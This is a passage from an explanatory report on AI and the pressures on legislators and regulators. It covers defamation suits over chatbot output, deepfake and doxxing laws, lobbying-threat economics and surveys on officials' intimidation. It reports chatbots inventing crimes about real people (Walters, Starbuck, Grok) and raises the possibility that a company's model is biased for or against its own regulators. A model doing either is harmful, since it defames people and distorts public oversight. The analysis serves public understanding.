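OpenAI has been open about wanting to influence such laws. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda with its positions on subjects including deepfakes and the accountability of advanced models. Its guidance for models, the Model Spec of October 2025, also listed protecting the company's "license to operate" from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals (OpenAI, 2025). This goal is reasonable for a company and mostly gives a model grounds to avoid crimes and scandals, but a critical regulator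 can also threaten a company's license to operate.

A model might criticize Quill a little too readily, or it might refuse to criticize her at all because its developer fears a headline about attacking a regulator. Refusing would protect her from legitimate questions. Either bias would be hard to spot in a single conversation, because a reader would have nothing to compare the answer with.

Outsiders could test whether a company's model is biased for or against people who regulate that company by asking several companies' models about legislators who sponsor AI bills and about similar colleagues who oppose those bills. If only one company's model was unusually harsh on the sponsors, that company would need to explain why. Anthropic's even-handedness scores compare political viewpoints, so they would miss a bias for or against people who regulate Anthropic.

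Enforcement creates a further conflict, because the companies decide which accounts to investigate. OpenAI bans lobbying with its models, whether a group supports or opposes its policy agenda. But OpenAI decides what counts as lobbying, can exempt approved partners from some of its rules, and can see more of what each side is writing than the other side can. Congressional offices are also customers. Hakeem Jeffries's office has paid for both companies' tools, and an aide who uses ChatGPT to draft hearing questions for an OpenAI witness is giving the company those questions. Nothing in the public record suggests that either company has used this access against an official, but an aide working on an AI bill might still prefer a model that runs on the office's own computers.

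## What the law allows and forbids

AI companies can refuse to produce material that is legal to publish. ChatGPT or Claude may decline to list Marta Quill's votes and power company shares, but an American legislature could not stop a person from publishing the same list.

### True but hostile profiles

In *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from punishing true statements about how officials do their jobs, whatever the speaker's motive. The Court overturned the conviction of a district attorney who had called local judges lazy. If critics had to prove their good intentions in court, they would often keep quiet, and voters would learn less. An opponent who wants to ruin Quill is as free to publish her votes as a reporter is, even if a language model compiles them. Breaking into her email to find more would be a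 crime.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a dossier even if nobody publishes it. Whoever compiles it needs a legal ground, must usually tell the person it describes within a month, and must let that person see the data and correct mistakes. Monsanto was fined for failing to tell policymakers about its file on them.

Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's political opinions. Organizations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the one for information that the person has "manifestly made public." That exception usually covers a legislator's speeches and party membership, but probably not a model's guess about which faction the legislator privately prefers.

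The EU's Court of Justice read these rules broadly in a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online. It ruled that a spouse's name could reveal an official's sexual orientation, and that Lithuania was publishing more than it needed to. The ruling protects families but leaves reporters with less public information to check.

The GDPR exempts purely personal use and requires member states to make exceptions for journalism, so a newspaper can generally keep a secret file on a minister. A lobbying firm can't rely on the journalism exception, but a data protection regulator can act only once it learns that the file exists. In Monsanto's case, French journalists revealed the file.

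### False claims and actual malice

The American rule on false claims about officials comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In 1960 *The New York Times* ran an ad by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that described police misconduct in Montgomery, Alabama. It contained small errors, such as the number of times the police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict and required officials to prove actual malice. The justices reasoned that people who had to guarantee every fact would hold back true criticism as well as false.

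Actual malice depends on what the speaker believed, not on ill will. The Supreme Court later explained that a speaker is reckless if they had serious doubts about a statement and published it anyway, and that failing to investigate is not enough. If an opponent sincerely believes a chatbot's story that Quill took bribes and posts it unchecked, Quill may well lose her case. Her chances are much better if the opponent had noticed that the story's links were dead. Courts have not settled whether knowing only that chatbots often invent things counts as serious doubt about a particular claim.

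The standard fits AI companies badly because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does. The company knows that some of its model's answers will be false, but not which ones. If courts require knowledge that the particular sentence was false, the company will almost always win, but if they treat general knowledge of errors as recklessness, it will be liable for every crime the model invents, however careful the company has been. When a public figure sues an institution, the required state of mind must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication, as Judge Adams (2026) wrote in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, quoting an earlier Delaware case. A court therefore cannot simply ask what the model believed. The people responsible are usually a reporter and an editor at a newspaper, but for a chatbot they might be engineers, managers or lawyers who have never heard of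 the plaintiff.

The law firm Benesch notes that when a chatbot gives one user a false answer, it is unclear who published it. It could be the company behind the chatbot, the user who typed the question, or no one.

### The suits against AI companies

#### Walters v. OpenAI

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. It correctly summarized the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it displayed a warning that it could not open documents, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the group. Riehl, who was on the group's board, established within an hour and a half that this was false, and he never published the claim.

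Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company on three grounds, which Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) summarizes. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, given the warnings and what he already knew. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with actual malice. He argued that simply releasing a chatbot known to invent things was negligent, but the court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, regardless of its precautions. Third, Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him.

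The ruling gives limited guidance because Walters's claim was so weak. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, suits of this kind will fail. It adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that a court would use to judge its care. An official whose constituents believed the false answer would have a better case than Walters did. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) says that the argument about reasonable readers will weaken as people trust chatbots more.

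#### Starbuck against Meta and Google

Senator Marsha Blackburn raised the case of the activist Robby Starbuck with Google at a Senate hearing in October 2025. Starbuck had first sued Meta, claiming that its AI had falsely placed him at the January 6 Capitol riot. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, according to The Verge's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. A settlement sets no precedent, and as of fall 2025 no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot.

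Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, seeking $15 million over 22 statements by its AI tools. Most of the statements accused him of crimes or abuse. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that anyone else received the statements, that Google acted with actual malice, or that he suffered harm. It did not argue that the statements were true. Adams rejected all three of Google's arguments on July 24, 2026.

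Starbuck's case differs from Walters's mainly because Starbuck had warned the company. He says that he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and that Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025. All 22 statements came after the second letter. If the right people at Google read the letters, knew the claims were false and did nothing, he might be able to prove actual malice. Such letters can help a plaintiff do this even though a model has no state of mind, because someone at the company learns from them that a particular claim is false.

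Other parts of the complaint are much weaker. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias". The chatbot could have made up these admissions, as it did the crimes, which is roughly what Google argued. Adams accepted the allegations because Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, but she noted that the evidence could look different later. She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers because the complaint did not include them. The ruling lets Starbuck demand documents and testimony from Google, but it does not establish that a company is liable for what its chatbot invents.

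An official in Blackburn's position could likewise send a letter and then sue over any repetition. This approach would work less well for open-weight models, which the developer can't recall.

#### Outside the United States

Courts in Europe do not apply the actual malice standard, so suing is often easier there. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered Elon Musk's company xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of a campaign group. The group did not have to prove what anyone at xAI had believed. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which gives officials a second ground for complaint. England requires proof of serious harm, which Tedone expects to be difficult if only one skeptical user saw the chatbot's answer.

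German law sets higher penalties for insulting or defaming politicians than for doing the same to private citizens. The European Court of Human Rights, however, has held since *Lingens v. Austria* in 1986 that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people.

### Deepfakes in election campaigns

In August 2026, 29 states had laws on election deepfakes in effect, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked laws in two others, California and Hawaii. Other published totals differ mainly in their date and in whether they include the blocked laws. The *Tracker* from Public Citizen, which campaigns for these laws, lists new ones in six states in 2026. A Georgia bill that had passed both chambers failed in January, so Senator Jon Ossoff had no state disclosure rule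 to use against the ads about his makeup.

#### Labels and bans

Most of the laws allow deepfakes as long as they carry a label. Colorado and Utah also require details such as who made the deepfake and when. Michigan's label is unusually direct and more informative than "AI GENERATED". *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026) describes an ad in which an AI-generated version of the state's attorney general recites the label, telling viewers that the video "depicts speech and conduct that did not occur". By July, AI-made ads in Michigan had led to only one campaign finance complaint.

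Minnesota, Texas and Maryland ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates. In Minnesota, labeling a deepfake is no defense if the maker intended to hurt the candidate or influence the election, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Maryland's ban applies all year, while the other two bans apply only for a set period before an election.

Laws that apply only shortly before an election leave large gaps. Texas bans deepfakes for 30 days before an election, and most labeling laws apply for 90 days, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. The Republican video of James Talarico came out in March, nearly eight months before the vote. The laws also protect candidates, so they usually don't help a regulator who isn't running for office. A regulator might do better in a state that lets people sue over the use of their face or voice. Wiley's *AI Restrictions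 in Political Ads* (2026) gives Montana and Virginia as examples, but notes that some states exempt political campaigns from such laws.

#### The rulings against California and Hawaii

California passed three laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. AB 2355 requires political committees to label AI-made ads. The other two went further and were challenged in court. AB 2839 banned people from maliciously distributing deceptive election content within 120 days of an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos about politicians, sued the day it became law. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025, as Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* recounts. The law allowed labeled parody, but the label had to be at least as large as any other text on the screen, which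 could ruin the joke. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections but held that the state could not censor political content in advance, and that people must judge for themselves what is true.

AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content. Mendez stopped California from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble because of Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated free speech. California appealed in September 2025.

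Hawaii's law, Act 191, failed for reasons similar to those in the Kohls case. According to State and Federal Communications (2026), the court found it "substantially overbroad" because satirists had to guess whether a post risked harming someone's reputation before publishing it. The court suggested that Hawaii could teach voters to recognize deepfakes or rely on existing defamation law.

Defamation law is a slow substitute for a ban on deepfakes. Starbuck needed nine months to get past a motion to dismiss, and a candidate attacked in October has only a few weeks before the election. But the courts' worry about bans is reasonable, since a politician who can get a deepfake removed quickly can do the same to satire. Label laws are easier to defend because they don't remove the content, although a label as intrusive as the one AB 2839 required for parody may fail too. The remaining bans look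 more vulnerable, especially Minnesota's.

#### The first legal threats

In late September 2026, lawyers for Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate in Wisconsin, sent her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a cease-and-desist letter over AI-generated videos, including one in which a fake Cooke says she wants to profit from corruption. Van Orden replied with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist" (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*). Such a letter has no legal force unless the sender is prepared to sue, and few candidates want to spend the last month of a campaign in court.

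In Texas, state representative Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick over ads that showed a fake Goodwin at a football game. She argued that the 30-day period should begin before early voting rather than election day. Patrick's campaign called the video an obvious parody and later removed the ads. A Democratic challenger in North Carolina sent a letter to a state senator, although the state has no law on AI in campaign ads.

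Oregon is investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress, over unlabeled ads attacking Representative Janelle Bynum and the governor. One ad gave both women glowing red eyes. Lockwood says nobody could mistake the ads for reality. If the state disagrees, he could face a fine of up to $10,000, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*. That defense would be much harder to make for the Ossoff video, because at least one viewer believed it.

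No federal law specifically regulates deepfakes in campaign ads. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban deceptive AI-made audio and video of federal candidates, but it had not advanced beyond introduction by June 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). House Democrats said in August that if they won the House, they would push for a law on election deepfakes in 2027. They won the House in November. Any such law would face the same First Amendment objections as California's AB 2839.

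### Sexual deepfakes

Legislators have found it easier to agree on sexual deepfakes. By January 2026, 46 states had laws against sexual deepfakes of adults, children or both. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Axios reports complaints that platforms handle these requests inconsistently. Free-speech groups worry that platforms will delete lawful posts to be safe. Trump added to that worry by telling Congress he planned to use the law himself.

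The Take It Down Act does not let victims sue the people who make the images. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let them sue, but it has stalled in the House. Elsewhere, victims are using existing law to sue the companies whose tools make the images. A British lawmaker is suing xAI for invasion of privacy over fake bikini pictures made with Grok, according to ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026). An EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, at least where it is likely to cause serious harm.

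### Home addresses and threats

Americans may generally publish a true address that they found lawfully. But federal law forbids publishing the addresses of certain federal officials and employees with the intent to threaten them or encourage violence. Making a threat is a separate crime. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors must show that the sender at least consciously ignored the risk that the words would sound threatening. That requirement would be awkward to apply if an AI agent wrote the message without its owner's knowledge.

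Some states also have laws meant to keep officials' addresses out of public view. New Jersey passed the best known, Daniel's Law, after a lawyer who had appeared before Judge Esther Salas came to her home in July 2020, killed her son Daniel and wounded her husband. Salas said the man had compiled a complete dossier on her family. The law lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that websites and data brokers remove their addresses, and sue those that refuse. Congress passed similar protection for federal judges in 2022.

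Legislators sought more protection after a gunman killed former Minnesota House speaker Melissa Hortman and her husband in June 2025 and wounded a state senator and his wife. Investigators said the suspect's notebooks contained the names of dozens of officials and a list of people-search websites. Within days, some legislatures removed members' addresses from their own websites.

The main objection is that an address can be evidence. Charlie Kratovil, a journalist in New Brunswick, New Jersey, discovered that the city's police director lived about two hours away. The city warned him under Daniel's Law not to publish the address. In 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the law in his case, though he remained free to name the town. That compromise is sensible because readers can judge the commute without knowing the street. But Kratovil could report the story only because he had access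 to the record. If officials could remove their addresses from every public file, nobody outside government could check whether Quill lives in her district.

European law is generally stricter about addresses. Posting one online usually requires a legal ground under the GDPR, and some countries have made doxxing a crime. Germany did so in 2021 to combat "enemy lists", which extremists had circulated with the names and addresses of politicians and activists. The Netherlands followed in 2024.

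### European rules on AI labels and political ads

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake to label it, unless the use is purely personal. Satire and fiction need only a notice that doesn't spoil the work, which avoids the problem with California's oversized label. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A site like The Wire by Acutus would test that exception, since someone apparently approved its articles but nobody put their name on them.

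A separate EU regulation on political advertising took full effect in October 2025. Political ads must name their sponsor, state what it paid and identify the election or law they concern. Advertisers may not use data about people's political opinions to target them online. The definition of a political ad covers messages designed to influence legislation and regulation as well as elections, so a paid campaign against an official who is drafting a pesticide rule could fall under it. American rules on sponsors mostly concern elections, so the sponsor of the same campaign in Washington could often stay anonymous. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply, which also took a legitimate tool away from small parties. The regulation does not apply to opinions that people post unpaid and in a personal capacity, which gives covert networks an incentive to disguise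 their posts as personal opinions.

### Lawful, unlawful or unsettled

The table gives the usual position, which can change with the facts, the state or the EU country.

| Act | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a true, hostile profile from public records | Lawful | Lawful for journalism; otherwise depends on the GDPR |
| Publishing a false accusation known to be false | Unlawful | Unlawful, and often a crime |
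| Repeating a chatbot's false accusation without checking it | Unsettled; the official must prove actual malice | Often unlawful |
| Running a chatbot that invents an accusation | Unsettled | Unsettled; one German court has ordered a company to stop |
| Publishing a labeled deepfake of a candidate | Lawful in most states; bans in three | Usually lawful, though national law may protect the person's image |
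| Publishing an unlabeled deepfake of a candidate | Depends on the state and the date | Unlawful unless the use is purely personal |
| Publishing a sexual deepfake without consent | Unlawful | Unlawful in many countries; a crime in all by June 2027 |
| Posting an official's home address | Usually lawful without intent to threaten; some states restrict it | Usually unlawful |
| Threatening an official | Unlawful | Unlawful |
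| Hiding who paid for an attack | Usually unlawful in election ads; often lawful elsewhere | Unlawful in political ads, including those about legislation |

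## Whether attacks change what officials decide

Defamation suits and disclosure rules deal with published attacks, but fear of an attack can lead a legislator to drop a bill before anything is published. Adam Smith described this kind of pressure in 1776, when he wrote that a member of Parliament who thwarted monopolists could expect "the most infamous abuse and detraction" however honest he was. Most modern economic theories of lobbying left it out and treated influence as an auction in which interest groups bid for favors with bribes and donations.

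### Silver or lead

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) added punishment to the auction model. The title, Spanish for "silver or lead?", refers to the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges. The model also covers milder punishments, including smear campaigns and legal harassment.

A pressure group wants a favor from an official. It offers a reward worth *b* and threatens a punishment that would cost the official *p*. Doing the favor costs the official *c*, which can stand for a guilty conscience, the trouble of keeping the deal secret or the risk of getting caught. The official earns a wage *w* either way, and yields if

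*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*

The left side is the official's payoff from yielding, and the right side is the payoff from refusing. The wage cancels out, leaving *b* + *p* ≥ *c*. An official therefore yields when the reward plus the harm avoided at least equals the cost of yielding, and each extra dollar of threatened harm lets the group offer a dollar less in reward.

Some officials refuse whatever the offer, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them. If the chance of meeting an official who can accept is γ, the group's expected profit is

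γ[π − β*f*(*b*)] − (1 − γ)ρ*g*(*p*)

Here π is the value of the favor. The functions *f* and *g* give the cost of delivering a reward or a punishment, and both rise faster as the amounts grow. The numbers β and ρ set the overall price of rewards and threats. The group pays for rewards only when officials accept and for punishments only when they refuse. Cheaper thugs, friendlier newspapers and weaker courts all lower ρ, and a language model that writes false articles and complaints might lower it too.

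Suppose a power company wants Marta Quill to bury a bill in her utilities committee. All numbers are invented and in thousands of dollars. Holding office is worth 100 to Quill, burying the bill would cost her 60, and half of all officials in her position would refuse any offer. A reward of *b* costs the company *b*²/30. A punishment of *p* costs the company *p*²/15 at first, and *p*²/60 once threats cost a quarter as much.

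| | Reward offered | Harm threatened | Smallest favor worth pursuing | Official's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats possible | 60 | 0 | 120 | 100 |
| Expensive threats | 40 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Cheap threats | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

With expensive threats, Quill gets 100 + 40 − 60 = 80 if she yields and 100 − 20 = 80 if she refuses. The company offers just enough to make the two equal, and officials in the model yield when there is a tie. When threats get cheaper, the company halves the reward and doubles the threat, which leaves Quill with 60 either way. Favors worth only 40 become worth pursuing, so companies that had left officials alone start to press them. An honest official who refuses also ends up with 60, because the company carries out its threat.

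Threats can also influence officials who would never accept a reward. In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) studied groups that could only harass officials and concluded that honest and able leaders might adopt bad policies or delay needed reforms. Rafael Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known several good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. He said they avoided hurting powerful interests because they thought about the possible consequences for themselves and their families.

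### Who still wants the job

The 2006 model starts with citizens deciding whether to apply for office. Each could earn a private-sector income that matches their ability, and applies only if office promises at least as much. The most able applicant gets the job. The officeholder's ability therefore equals the figure in the last column of the table, which falls from 100 to 60 as threats become possible and then cheap. The company wanted only a favor, but its threats also deter the most able people from applying.

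Dal Bó and colleagues show that if less able officials maintain weaker courts and libel laws, threats become even cheaper and the next candidates are even worse.

But private earnings are a crude measure of how good a legislator someone would be. People also run for office because they care about a cause, and someone who cares a great deal about AI safety or school funding may be both able and hard to frighten. The evidence for this part of the theory is mixed. Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found in *Plata y Plomo* that better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public contracts where criminal groups operated, and that they suffered more violence as a result. This fits the idea that groups turn to threats when rewards stop working. However, the 2006 model relies on higher pay attracting better politicians, whereas in this study it instead changed how politicians behaved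 once in office.

### What makes a threat work

Carrying out a threat costs the company money, and punishing Quill after she has refused will not get it the favor. She might reasonably refuse because she doubts the company would follow through. The 2006 model assumes that she believes the threat.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a group that deals with a series of officials, one after another. A few groups are "tough" and always punish a refusal, but officials can't tell which. An ordinary group can gain by punishing an early refusal, because later officials will suspect that it is tough and accept smaller payments. In an illustration with ten officials, the group would certainly punish any of the first six who refused, and could buy their favors for 1.7 each when the moral cost of a favor was 3. Near the end of the series,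 the group has fewer officials left to impress, so its threat weakens and the price of a favor rises.

Punishing a few officials can influence many others. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. A smear is less frightening than murder, but a group that ruins one legislator's career may hope for a similar ratio of officials who yield to officials attacked.

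An attacker's reputation for punishing officials deters later officials only if they see the punishment and know what it was for. Covert campaigns make this harder. The operators who attacked Sanae Takaichi hid their part in it, so another Japanese politician who saw the posts would not have learned to keep quiet about Inner Mongolia. But an attack can backfire if voters learn who is behind it, since being attacked by a powerful interest may suggest that the target is honest. An attacker therefore gains most when officials know the source and voters don't.

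For a threat to change Quill's vote, the harm must also depend on how she votes. If people will abuse her either way, the harm appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so she might as well vote as she thinks best. But holding office is still worth less to her. Indiscriminate abuse should therefore change few votes but drive people out of office. If language models make it normal for every official to be abused constantly, they could even weaken threats from people who want something specific.

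Some attackers don't need the official to yield. They may want the official to resign, lose, or waste time on explanations, and a secret campaign can achieve any of these. ρ is the price of harming an official, so cheap text does not always lower it. The posts about Takaichi cost almost nothing and did her almost no harm. AI probably lowers ρ most where the text itself causes the trouble, as with complaints that an ethics commission has to read.

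Successful threats are also hard to count. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) argues that interest groups win support partly by threatening to fund an opponent, and that they don't have to spend the money when the threat works. By the same logic, a year without attacks on legislators who write AI bills could mean that nobody made threats or that every threat worked.

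### What officials report

Surveys avoid part of this problem by asking officials directly. *Intimidation of State and Local Officeholders* (Ramachandran, Lee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, is one of the most detailed. It draws on a survey of 354 state legislators in the fall of 2023, five surveys that reached 1,744 local officeholders, such as council members, and interviews with about three dozen current and former legislators.

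The surveys measured abuse in general, from insults to physical attacks, and included no questions about whether AI had produced any of it. They also predate most of the AI tools that can now compile a profile or write a hundred complaints.

| | State legislators | Local officeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Current term and the campaign before it | Previous three months |
| Received threats | 43% | 18% |
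| Experienced harassment | 43% | 36% |
| Abused over policy positions | 87% | 44% |
| Less willing to advocate contentious policies | 21% | 39% |
| Less willing to run for higher office | 12% | 37% |

Among local officeholders, 39% also said that abuse had made them less willing to run for reelection. In the table, state legislators report more threats than local officeholders but less effect on their behavior. Legislators may have more staff and be less easily upset by abuse, or those who minded it most may never have run for the legislature. People in higher office may also be less willing to admit in a survey that abuse affects them.

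Abuse appears to deter some legislators from advocating contentious policies. Only 21% of the legislators said it had made them less willing to do so, but 53% believed it had deterred their colleagues. Both figures can be accurate, since many legislators may know of the same deterred colleague. The true share of legislators deterred is probably between the two.

Women in local office reported more threats than men (23% vs. 16%) and larger effects. Among women, 48% said they were less willing to work on controversial topics, compared with 34% of men, and the same shares said they were less willing to run again. Local officeholders of color reported more threats than white officeholders (25% vs. 18%).

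The pattern was different in the state legislatures, where 46% of men and 35% of women reported threats and there was no clear difference by race. Ramachandran and colleagues point out that this survey counted a legislator threatened once in three years the same as one threatened monthly, so it could miss differences in frequency. Women were nearly four times as likely as men to report abuse of a sexual nature, which sexual deepfakes would now add to.

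The legislators' survey went to everyone serving in 2023. The country has more than 7,000 legislative seats, and fewer than one in twenty legislators responded. The researchers weighted the answers by party, sex, region and other traits, but weighting cannot correct the results if legislators who had suffered abuse were more likely to respond. The local surveys used random samples, though people could still decline.

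None of these answers shows that a threat changed a particular vote. One Republican legislator with moderate views on abortion had received death threats from people who wanted to abolish abortion, and other threats from supporters of legal marijuana. "It comes from every direction," the legislator said. Abuse like this gives legislators a reason to avoid a subject rather than take a side on it. If legislators who write AI bills have the same experience, the most likely result is fewer bills, with little change in what the remaining ones contain.

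### Whether the Bores campaign deterred anyone

Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, warned during his losing race for Congress that Leading the Future's spending against him would deter other state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). He also wrote, in an article summarized on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), that the race would send a message to every other politician.

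The campaign met the conditions for a credible threat better than any covert operation did. Leading the Future attacked in public, other politicians knew which law had provoked it, and it had enough money to do it again. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who pledged about $3.5 million to support Bores, said he got involved because of OpenAI's "threats to make examples of candidates". Larsen is an investor in Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and OpenAI says it does not direct the super PAC. But in the reputation model, it matters little whether anyone made the threat explicitly, as long as other officials infer it.

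Public evidence so far gives little sign that the attacks changed what officials decide. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Bores has since founded an AI policy nonprofit, Who Decides, which has raised $10 million. By mid-September, he said, seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the election, as had 16 members of Congress in a single week. All of them were Democrats. Politicians who thought his cause was politically toxic probably would not have contacted him. But Bores was promoting a new organization and did not name any of them, and the 16 members called just after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI. Calling him privately is also much less risky than sponsoring a bill.

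Lawmakers have also continued to write AI rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in late 2025, months after Leading the Future formed. Six states passed new laws on election deepfakes in 2026, and Doug Fiefia won his Utah Senate race after refusing to drop his AI transparency bill. Brad Carson runs a committee that spent more than $6 million supporting Bores. Before the vote, Carson said that the eventual winner, Micah Lasher, was "very good on AI issues too" and that Carson's side would win either way.

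These examples can't rule out deterrence, because they would not include a legislator who quietly decided against sponsoring a bill. The deepfake laws are also weak evidence against it, since such laws are popular and seldom threaten an AI company's main business. Attacks may also have changed the content of bills. Leading the Future opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted a modified version, and the draft bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would have overridden state laws, much as the super PAC wanted. Ordinary lobbying, or a sincere preference for one national rule, could explain both.

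A better test would compare legislators by how exposed they are to such attacks. If the campaign against Bores frightened legislators, those in state office who plan to run for Congress should have become less likely to sponsor AI bills after it started, while colleagues who plan to keep their seats or retire should have changed much less. Bill sponsorship is public, so researchers could run this test with existing records.

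Deterrence may be weak partly because the other side also spent money. By mid-June, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to help Bores, more than Leading the Future spent against him. In the model, a legislator facing a threat worth 40 has little reason to yield if an ally will provide protection worth 40. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, found both sides active in the midterms. But a state legislator can't be sure of getting the same help as a nationally famous candidate in Manhattan, and may not want to owe their seat to one AI company after another's allies attacked them.

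A legislator who yields to an attack and abandons an AI bill also gives up a popular position. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gioino notes, though, that majorities have supported stricter gun laws for decades and Congress has rarely acted. A determined opponent can do a bill's sponsor more harm than mild support from voters can offset.

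### Officials who face no voters

An attack ad has little direct effect on a regulator who never runs for office. But the regulator still depends on an agency head, the politicians who make appointments, and often a future employer, so an attacker needs to persuade far fewer people than in an election.

Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* summarizes the economist Clare Leaver's model of this weakness. In the model, an evaluator judges a regulator's work, and the regulated company can release information that damages the regulator's reputation. A regulator who worries about the next job therefore has a reason to keep the company content. Leaver also compared American states and found that where utility regulators served shorter terms, and so had to think about their next job sooner, they reviewed electricity companies' rates less often and households paid higher prices. States with short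 terms may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that fear of complaints caused the higher prices. It comes closer than the surveys to measuring an effect on officials' decisions, but it doesn't involve violence, smears or AI.

Lawsuits can have the same effect. During Argentina's economic collapse in 2002, banks could easily take legal action against their regulators. Mario Blejer, the new head of the central bank, asked for legal immunity, partly because the bank could not attract distinguished people to its board, which had two empty seats. Congress refused and Blejer resigned. The case matches the model's prediction about who will take the job, although a central bank in a financial crisis would have had trouble recruiting even without the lawsuits.

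Dal Bó and colleagues used this case to work out when immunity helps. Suppose a court or ethics commission throws out a share θ of false accusations. The expected harm to an honest official from a threat of harm *p* is then (1 − θ)*p*. If the threatened harm is 40 and the commission rejects 90% of false complaints, the expected harm is 4. If hundreds of AI-written complaints overwhelm its staff and it rejects only half, the expected harm is 20. Immunity would reduce the harm to zero, but it would also protect officials who take bribes. In the model, immunity is therefore worth granting where courts are bad at telling true accusations from false ones, but not where they are good at it. Hiring more investigators for the commission would protect honest regulators without sheltering corrupt ones.

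Complaints and appointments leave few public records, and nobody appears to have documented a case in which AI-written complaints changed a regulator's decision. There is more evidence about public comments. American agencies usually have to invite comments before they adopt a rule, and must consider their substance. Officials are not supposed to count comments as votes, but they can see from a large number of hostile ones how much trouble a rule may bring them.

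In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, considered rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. According to the Los Angeles Times, the district received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI tools for grassroots campaigns. The board rejected the rules seven to five. When the district's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written the comments.

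The margin was two votes, so the comments could have decided the result. But businesses and local governments also opposed the rules, and it is unclear how much of the text a model wrote. Most board members are county supervisors or city council members, so they face voters in those jobs. The campaign attacked a rule rather than a person, but it matters for individual regulators because it made opposition look larger than it may have been. A board member who believed that 20,000 residents were angry would expect more personal trouble from voting yes than those residents would really have caused.

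Officials who carry out rules can also respond to attacks by quitting. In an April 2023 survey that Ramachandran and colleagues cite, 30% of local election administrators said people had harassed, abused or threatened them because of their job. The resulting departures meant that more than one in five administrators would run their first presidential election in 2024. An agency that loses experienced staff may write weaker rules even if no one changes their mind.

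### Scrutiny, backlash and money

Officials ought to change some decisions because of what critics might publish. A legislator may return a donation before a vote, or sell shares in a company she regulates, because she fears an opposition researcher, and voters are better off when she does.

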